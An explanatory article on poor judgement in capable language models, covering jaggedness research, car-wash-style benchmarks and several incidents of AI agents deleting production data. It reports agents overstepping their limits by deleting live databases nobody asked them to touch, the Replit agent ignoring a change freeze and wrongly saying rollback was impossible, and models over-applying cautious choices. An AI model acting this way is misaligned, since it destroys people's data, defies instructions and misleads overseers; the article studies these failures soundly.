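# Poor judgement in capable language models: where they fail in software, business and physical work

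## What counts as poor judgement in a capable model

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. The most capable ones can write large pieces of software and solve hard mathematical problems, but they still make practical choices that a competent person would immediately see are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of both. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in March 2026 that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. In April 2026, an agent (a language model that acts through tools) running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses, though nobody had asked it to delete anything (Financial Express, *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*).

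The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR got 11 hours 59 minutes from its whole set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the published ones, and it warns that the true value could often be half or double its estimate. But even seven hours is a lot of skilled work, and a person needs far less time than that to see that deleting stored data is a bad way to fix a login problem.

### Agents, permissions and the live system

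A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, someone connects it to tools such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a form for placing orders. A surrounding program reads the model's output, runs certain passages as commands and feeds the results back as text. The model then responds with the next command. This loop can run for a long time without a person watching.

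Permissions determine what the agent's commands can do. They are usually tied to an account or a token, a string of characters that gives any program presenting it whatever access its issuer chose. The agent can use any token in a file it can read, even if nobody provided that token for the job. A token created for a harmless task may also permit deletion, as one did at PocketOS.

Software teams normally keep more than one version of a system. Production is the live version, which holds real customers' records. Staging is a copy where developers try out changes before releasing them, and a mistake there does little harm beyond lost time. The commands look alike in both, sometimes differing only in one name or number, and an action that is sensible in staging can ruin a business in production. Newer models can still confuse the two. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей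 ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had done so and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

All this makes a poor choice more harmful. Bad advice in a chat has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent's bad command takes effect at once unless a permission setting or confirmation step blocks it.

### Judgement and four neighbouring failures

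Judgement means choosing an action that fits the purpose and circumstances of a task, including unstated ones. It depends on the choice rather than the outcome, so an engineer who deletes a table on a hunch has judged badly even if it was the right table. An agent that asks for permission before opening each file also shows poor judgement, because it is more cautious than the task requires.

In many of the hard cases, the right answer depends on a fact that the request leaves out. This is an unstated condition, also called a hidden constraint in papers. Four other kinds of failure can look the same to an observer.

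| Failure | Example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing a fact | A model recommends a railway line that closed after its training data ends | Newer data, or a search |
| Inventing a fact | A model cites a court ruling that does not exist | An admission that it has no source |
| Lacking information nobody supplied | A model plans a peanut dish for a guest whose allergy nobody mentioned | One more sentence from the user |
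| Knowingly breaking an instruction | An agent restates the rule against editing a file, then edits the file | Obeying the rule |
| Poor judgement | A model advises someone to walk to the car wash and leave the car at home | Using what the request already implies |

Poor judgement is hardest to distinguish from missing information. Some facts cannbe inferred from a request, such as a stranger's allergy from a dinner invitation, while others are obvious, such as the need to bring the car to a car wash. In between are facts the model could get by looking or asking, and whether it should do so depends on how much effort that takes and how much harm a mistake could cause. A careful host asks guests about allergies because asking is easy and a mistake could be serious. An agent that skips an easy check before an action it cannot undo has judged badly, even if someone else should have supplied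 the missing fact.

It is also hard to establish whether a model acted knowingly. The best available evidence is what it wrote before it acted. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model is answering a new question. Researchers can at least test whether errors point in one direction. Work from the summer 2025 Anthropic Fellows Program split the errors of reasoning models into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistent. As tasks got harder and the models' reasoning got longer, variance made up a larger share of the error. This is evidence against interpreting every destructive act as the pursuit of a wrong goal. Poor judgement can still be systematic, because a model can give the same foolish advice every time without defying anyone.

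*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses a much broader definition, counting as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. Poor judgement falls mostly under contextual relevance. The survey also separates outright failure from performance that looks adequate until a small change in the task makes it fail, which is a reason not to trust a single good answer.

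Real cases rarely fit in one row of the table, because an agent's action depends on several facts and rules at once, and the agent must decide whether to check each gap. PocketOS is typical. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read how the hosting company's storage works. The founder did not know how much the token allowed. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, he says that the coding tool's built-in rules and his own project's rules both failed. But the rule that the agent reproduced forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A competent colleague would have used judgement to extend the rule to the deletion without being told.

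One way to classify such a case is to check whether the agent could have acted better knowing only what it knew. Here it clearly could have, by stopping to ask, so its judgement failed, even if other things failed too. The token's broad permissions and the lack of a confirmation step explain how the mistake got so far, but not why the agent made it.

### Where the idea of jaggedness came from

A model is unevenly reliable, or jagged, when it performs well on some tasks but fails at others that people find as easy or easier. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted the same pattern in earlier computers, which could be very good at some demanding tasks yet struggle with seemingly basic ones such as perception.

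The current word, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports a field experiment run with Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and 758 of its consultants. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in spring 2023), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting. About half, 385, developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The other 373 worked on a business case, in which they used a spreadsheet and a set of interviews to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth.

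Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Organization Science* that consultants using GPT-4 on the shoe tasks completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and earned quality scores about 32% higher. But GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the business case. Those without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and instruction. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Graders who did not know the correct answer still rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

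The designers built the business case to be difficult for GPT-4 and pretested it several times to make sure, so the 19-point average drop does not measure how often AI misleads consultants. The experiment also measured people using a model, so part of the drop came from consultants accepting fluent answers. The further drop in the group given instruction is statistically weak, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The lasting finding is that the two assignments seemed similarly difficult to professionals, but only one was within GPT-4's abilities.

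The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 (Gans, 2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*). It applied the idea of unevenness to the tool itself instead of to the results of people using it. In a later example, Karpathy described a model that reorganises 100,000 lines of code but also advises walking to the car wash (recorded in dsebastien's personal notes, *Jagged Intelligence*). Helen Toner writes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep getting better but also keep being bad at things, in ways that are hard to make sense of.

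### Unevenness in current models

Models' weak spots have changed since 2023 but have not disappeared. METR notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so often enough to distort the curve behind its 12-hour figure. Differences between kinds of work are larger. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026) in January, reported that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software and research. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's figure for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Not all of these shortfalls reflect poor judgement, since METR attributes the one on visual computer work partly to poor perception.

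A cleaner comparison gives the same models two tasks in one subject. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on solving school and competition mathematics problems and on grading solutions that reached the right answer through clearly flawed reasoning, such as shuffled steps or a missing essential step. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Claude Fable 5 was the best grader, judging 83.4% of the flawed solutions correctly, while GPT-5 judged 51.6% correctly. The gap was much smaller for human volunteers, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly.

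The human volunteers worked only on the easier problems, so their absolute scores are not easily compared with the models', though Claude Fable 5 still scored higher than they did. Grading a proof also differs from choosing an action. Still, solving is easier than checking for these 2026 models, whereas people generally find checking easier.

Improving a model's average performance does not necessarily fix this, as a small calculation by Gans shows. Gans compares a model's knowledge to pylons under a bridge, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk would still be on the long ones.

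In the full version, the pylons fall at random along a line of possible tasks, with density λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Users therefore meet gaps that are, on average, twice as wide as the average gap, however large λ becomes. In this model, the expected squared error within a gap averages a sixth of the gap's length, so for a randomly chosen task it is 1/(3λ). The error shrinks as knowledge gets denser, but it remains just as uneven across tasks relative to its average.

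This shows only that unevenness can persist as a model improves. The result depends on new knowledge being added at random. A developer who trained a model on its known failures would fill the widest gaps first, which would change the overall pattern.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, turns the metaphor of jaggedness into something one can calculate. It calls models jagged because they reach expert level on many challenging tasks and fail at others that are simple for most people. The definition compares models with people, whose skills are also uneven, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would count as smooth. So would a model that was worse than people by the same amount at everything.

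Anyone who wants to draw up a profile first has to decide which abilities to compare. Morris and colleagues offer three schemes:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, make a short and principled list, but success on them may not carry over to real work.
- Practical skills, such as coding and writing, mean more to users, but the list runs to hundreds or thousands of entries.
- Deployed impacts, meaning the tasks for which people actually use AI, suit policymakers, but they shift with the economy and always lag behind it.

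For each task, the method takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of the spread of people's scores. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the human average. Morris and colleagues cap z at a value such as 3 in either direction, so that one score far above the human range doesn't dominate the others. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. They give an example that applies the method to two Google models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

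| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on average and also smoother, because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. Two tests are far too few to show that models in general are getting smoother, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. The tests also use different human baselines, since the mathematics score compares the model with a group of experts and the puzzle score compares it with ordinary people. The profile is more useful than the index for choosing a model for a particular job, because the index shows how uneven a model is but not where it is strong or weak.

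Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably endure, though it may be a passing stage on the way to more general systems. They are also unsure whether it makes systems safer or more dangerous. A very uneven system may be less able to carry out a long plan without human help, and so less likely to escape control. But a system with great skill in coding or science and little awareness of context may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, which they call the "Golem Problem". That is close to what happened at PocketOS. Neither test in the worked example measures awareness of context, so a profile built from them could look smooth even for a system with the weakness that led to the loss of PocketOS's database.

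## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

The simplest way to test a model's awareness of context is to ask an everyday question whose answer depends on an unstated condition. The best-known example spread in February 2026. A Mastodon user, Kévin (@knowmadd), told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, even though the car had to be at the car wash to be washed.

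The question was already circulating before this post of 15 February, which papers usually credit as its source. Two days earlier, 柯 (2026) reported in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, that a similar exchange with ChatGPT had gone viral on X. ChatGPT had recommended walking, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer then tried two chatbots. ChatGPT again recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Other people got the right answer from ChatGPT, so a single screenshot is weak evidence about any model.

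### Opper's test of 53 models

Wunderlich reported a much larger test on 19 February in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that gives programs access to many models through one service. Each model got the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On one run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times, and only five chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

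The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% on the single run to 20% over ten runs (106 correct answers out of 530), although Wunderlich describes the ten-run results as worse. The repeats made it possible to tell which of the 11 models that answered correctly on the single run had been lucky.

Some of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose to drive on the first run because, it argued, walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It made the same argument on all ten reruns but chose to walk each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose to walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Both Claude answers mention the car going through the wash, which should have settled the question.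 This fits the claim in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) that models have the knowledge but do not use it.

Opper also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the number is 46 by the article's ten-run scores, because seven models beat 71.5%.

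### Is the question fair?

One complaint was that the question doesn't specify where the car is. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes users who blamed the people asking for leaving out information. *The Car Wash Test* argues that in ordinary conversation, a listener assumes the car is with its owner and runs unless someone mentions special circumstances. The wording also supports this reading, since offering "drive" as an option makes little sense if the car is already at the car wash.

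In a more direct check, Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a profile that included the facts that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model's correct answers rose from 0 out of 20 to 6. The missing location may explain some of the failures, but the model still recommended walking 14 times when it was told where the car was.

Models also fail on everyday questions that explicitly state the deciding condition. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 500 such questions, and at least one model failed on 211 of them (42.2%). That figure tends to rise as more models are tested, so it is not the error rate of any one model.

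Opper's respondents were an unscreened crowd with two buttons and, in Wunderlich's words, "no time to think", so some may have clicked at random. Random clicking could explain part of the shortfall in the human score of 71.5%. To explain all of it, 57% of respondents would have had to guess, assuming that guessers were right half the time and that everyone who read the question properly chose to drive. More careful raters do much better on questions of this kind. In a later study described below, trained raters chose the required action 96.5% of the time, although the researchers had dropped questions on which the raters disagreed. The 71.5% is probably best treated as the score of people answering in a hurry.

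Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, defended the models differently, saying that those that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, so they answer without first writing out their reasoning. Opper's results fit this only in part. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time.

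### Changing the distance

Most explanations of the failure point to the distance, a prominent cue that suggests walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the cue and the unstated condition combine, using seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They put the word "Final:" after the question and read off how likely the model was to continue with WALK or with DRIVE, without letting it write anything else. The score for a distance d is

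s(d) = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A positive score means the model is more likely to answer WALK than DRIVE. At a score of 2.2, for example, it is about nine times as likely.

The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did this for the car wash, where driving is always right, and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the best choice really does depend on the distance. If the condition controlled the decision, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve would follow the coffee curve at a lower level:

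s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ,

where δ is a negative number that stands for the pull of the condition.

All seven models fitted the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Four of the models serve as examples.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it would drive for coffee | First distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
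|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B recommends walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommends driving at every distance, but its preference for walking also falls as the distance grows. It passes because that preference is weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the need to bring the car only has to shift it slightly. Someone who saw only its car wash answers would give it too much credit for noticing this need.

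The same pattern can also produce right answers. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise, varying the price at a cheaper shop that can't provide the service and the distance someone must carry a heavy purchase. The paired curves again had similar shapes, but this time the condition affected the answers enough that most models chose correctly at every value. A model can treat a condition as one consideration among several and still give good advice if it gives the condition enough weight, which it usually doesn't in the car wash question.

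These scores measure a model's inclination before it has reasoned, and they come from only seven models. A model can also answer differently when it writes a full response. GPT-OSS-120B passed all six wordings of the car wash question here, but in Opper's test it was right in one of ten runs.

### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and gave each prompt to 14 models ten times. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition rules out the option that a cue suggests. The rest include versions without the condition and versions with a stronger or weaker cue. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' on 89.7% of a sample.

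| Kind of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or a time window | The shop has closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: something needed first is missing | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

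Average accuracy across the 142 prompts was 84.2%, so the models usually accounted for the unstated condition. Conditions about presence were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. On those prompts, GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0%, Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that had passed the distance test, got 31.7% and had the lowest overall accuracy of the 14.

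The strength of the cue mattered here too. For 19 scenarios the researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue, such as a car wash 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away and two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

More surprisingly, average accuracy was only 73.9% on the prompts without the condition, such as one about walking to the car wash to pick up a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the trick questions. This suggests that some models choose to drive out of general caution, whether or not the car needs to be there. HOB can't establish this, because the two versions of a question often differ in other ways, including length, which differed by ten words on average. The grading model could also see a description of the condition.

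### Pairs of questions that differ by one fact

Li and colleagues therefore built a tighter test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions. Each pair has an active version, in which the unstated condition holds, and a removed version, in which a small edit removes the condition and reverses the right answer. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. On average, the two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word.

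To select the questions, five trained raters judged every version of 141 candidate scenarios. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. At least four raters had to agree on the best action, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact differed between versions. In the 100 scenarios that passed, raters chose the action that the condition requires in 96.5% of judgements on active versions and 9.8% on removed versions.

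Going by its label, HOB's own car wash scenario was among 15 that failed this check even after a rewrite. This suggests that a good pair is harder to write than it looks. It does not prove that the viral question is unclear, because every version of the scenario had to pass and the problem may have been in any of them.

In July 2026 the researchers put the finished questions to ten models, seven times each, as a choice between two labelled options. Let pA be the probability that a model picks the action the condition requires (driving, say) in the active version, and pR the probability that it picks the same action in the removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

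S = pA − pR.

A model that answers "drive" for having the car washed and "walk" for buying the gift card has a selectivity of 1, and one whose answer doesn't depend on the condition has a selectivity of 0.

Selectivity converts directly into an accuracy. A model is right with probability pA on active versions and 1 − pR on removed ones. The average of the two, its balanced accuracy, is

½[pA + (1 − pR)] = ½[1 + (pA − pR)] = (1 + S)/2.

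Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4 has a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so S = 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81.

A benchmark made only of trick questions reports pA and nothing else. The difference between that score and balanced accuracy is

pA − ½(1 + pA − pR) = ½[pR − (1 − pA)].

Here pR is how often the model over-applies the condition, and 1 − pA is how often it misses it. The trick-question score is therefore too high whenever over-application is the more common error. A model that always picks the cautious action gets every trick question right, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A model that always picks the other action has the same selectivity and balanced accuracy but gets every trick question wrong.

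| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Imaginary model that is always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so a test with only trick questions would have overstated every model's score. The overstatement was largest for GPT-5.4, at 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first on trick questions alone but came fourth on balanced accuracy. It usually chose the cautious action in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, and there was no scenario in which it usually missed the condition. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, who scored 0.87, and the difference was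 slight.

Models again missed the condition most often when it concerned presence. Pooled over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose to drive 46% of the time on average. Over-application was about as common for presence as for the other kinds, so the models weren't compensating for this weakness with extra caution.

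An overly cautious answer that leads to a needless drive is less alarming than one that leaves the car at home, but testers can easily overlook it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers. When they told it which condition the scenario was about, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to versions with that condition removed. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors.

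CORE-100 also has limitations. The human score is optimistic because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. The presence result is based on only 16 scenarios. Claude drafted the texts, which might have favoured the two Claude models, though they came only fourth and sixth on balanced accuracy. The benchmark tests choices between two options, which is narrower than the open-ended advice people usually ask for.

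### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests a wider range of traps with 100 questions in 20 categories. Some resemble the car wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Others work differently, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the fix or call the provider. Of the eight models tested without extra instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% when it reasoned before answering and 77.3% when it didn't. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 39.7%.

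Models averaged 40.0% in the category closest to the car wash question, which was one of the two hardest. The other hard category concerned viewpoints from which the object asked about isn't visible. Models averaged 95.0% in the easiest category, exponential growth, and Tang suggests this is because classic puzzles of that type are common in training data. There were three questions that every model got wrong on every run, and ten that no model got wrong.

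Reasoning before answering raised scores by about three percentage points overall, but its effect on single categories is hard to judge. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three times. A category of five questions would then have 15 answers per model, so each answer would change the score by 6.7 points. On questions like the car wash, reasoning appeared to raise GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points, or two answers, and lower Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7 points, or one answer.

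BrainBench also lacks a human baseline, though its questions are meant to be trivial for people. It measures accuracy on trick questions and has no paired versions of them, so a model could raise its score by becoming more suspicious of every question. It is more useful for showing that the car wash question is one of many traps than for ranking models by judgement.

### Prompts that fix the answer

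If a model fails because it never considers the purpose of the trip, telling it to do so might help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question about a car wash 100 metres away, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question. The most important addition was STAR, a job-interview method that makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone and inside the much longer prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product.

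| Instructions | Model | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and car | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| STAR inside the product's prompt, first user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
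| STAR inside the product's prompt, second user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

Success seems to have depended on how the model wrote the task step. In all 17 successes with the role and STAR, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there. A model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so once the written task includes the car, the model easily reaches the answer to drive.

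The product's prompt was more than 60 lines long and also included STAR, but it told the model to "lead with specifics" and keep its answers short. Jo argues that these instructions made the model answer first and reason afterwards. In one manual test, it first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps, found that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. That fits Jo's explanation, but Jo did not test it by removing the instructions. The long prompt also gave the model the role of a job candidate, which could have changed its answers in other ways. Jo also did not try the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model might have scored 100 out of 100 without STAR.

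Both studies asked only the question whose answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 questions, with four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that must be true for the goal to succeed, and the third to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, all planned in advance, only one raised selectivity by a statistically reliable amount. The prompt to break down the goal, which is the most like STAR, raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. The same prompt appeared to lower GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.06.

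Listing conditions would look more useful than it is if it were tested only on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it left the model's accuracy on active versions almost unchanged and raised over-application by about five points, so selectivity fell by 0.04. The two tests differ in format and scoring as well as pairing, so the disagreement may have more than one cause. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. It did much more damage, raising DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 points and lowering its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* rescored four prompts of the same types and found that all of them increased the harm on questions without the condition.

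These findings do not contradict Jo's result for Sonnet 4.5, which could only improve on that one question. Most models in the paired test already did well on the active versions, so a prompt could improve those answers only a little but could make the models much more cautious. Li and colleagues did not test STAR, and they tried only one wording of each prompt.

Stating the condition itself worked better for the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on active versions by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 12 points. Jo's facts about the car helped less than STAR did, perhaps because they gave the car's location without saying that it had to be at the car wash. However, a user who thinks to state the condition has usually already worked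 out the answer.

### Which failures have gone

The original car wash question is now a weak test of judgement. In a later poll by Opper, all six models chose to drive, but Sonar Pro's answer cited the car wash test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that models have since learned the example from Reddit. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Grok, Sonnet and Kimi models still wrongly argued for walking, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro argued for driving.

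CORE-100 is better evidence of progress because its scenarios were new in July 2026. On its presence questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the required action every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. These four models now rarely miss the condition, at least when they choose between two options. On HOB's presence questions, which Opus 4.6 answered in its own words, it got only 80.6% right. Other models still often miss the condition on CORE-100's presence questions, where GPT-5.4 chose the required action only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

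All ten models still show over-application. DeepSeek's two models come closest to the human raters, picking the cautious action in 12% of removed versions compared with the raters' 10%. Models released since September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, appear to have no published results on these tests yet. The July figures may therefore understate what the best models can do, and it is unknown whether the newest ones are more selective or only more cautious.

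## Deleting files and databases

An agent that overlooks that a database is the live one can delete months of a company's records in seconds. In five publicly reported incidents or groups of incidents from July 2025 to July 2026, agents deleted data that nobody wanted deleted. Most of the accounts come from the people who lost the data, so they are better evidence of how such deletions happen than of how often they happen.

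### Replit and Gemini CLI, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from a user's descriptions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything in the live system. Fortune reported on 23 July 2025 that the agent nevertheless deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, which is the only clue to what it had assumed before it acted.

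Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in the development environment, where programmers build and test software, had deleted data from the production database. The two environments were not separated. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

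Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without approval, so it disobeyed an instruction and may also have shown poor judgement. The incident shows most clearly that instructing an agent to freeze changes doesn't stop it if it still has permission to make them. It is poor evidence about any particular model, because Fortune names the product but not the model it used.

In the same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, described losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. If the destination folder doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file being moved. Each file therefore took the same name and replaced the one before it, and Gupta could not find the files afterwards. Listing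 the new folder first would have shown that it wasn't there. No one had forbidden the move or given the agent unusual powers, so this case shows the failure to check more clearly than the Replit one.

### Alexey Grigorev's course site, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses and lost its live system on 26 February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was moving another of his sites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that can create or destroy whole sets of servers, networks and databases. To avoid the cost and trouble of a separate setup, he had the new site share infrastructure with the course platform. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production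 setup, including its database and snapshots*.

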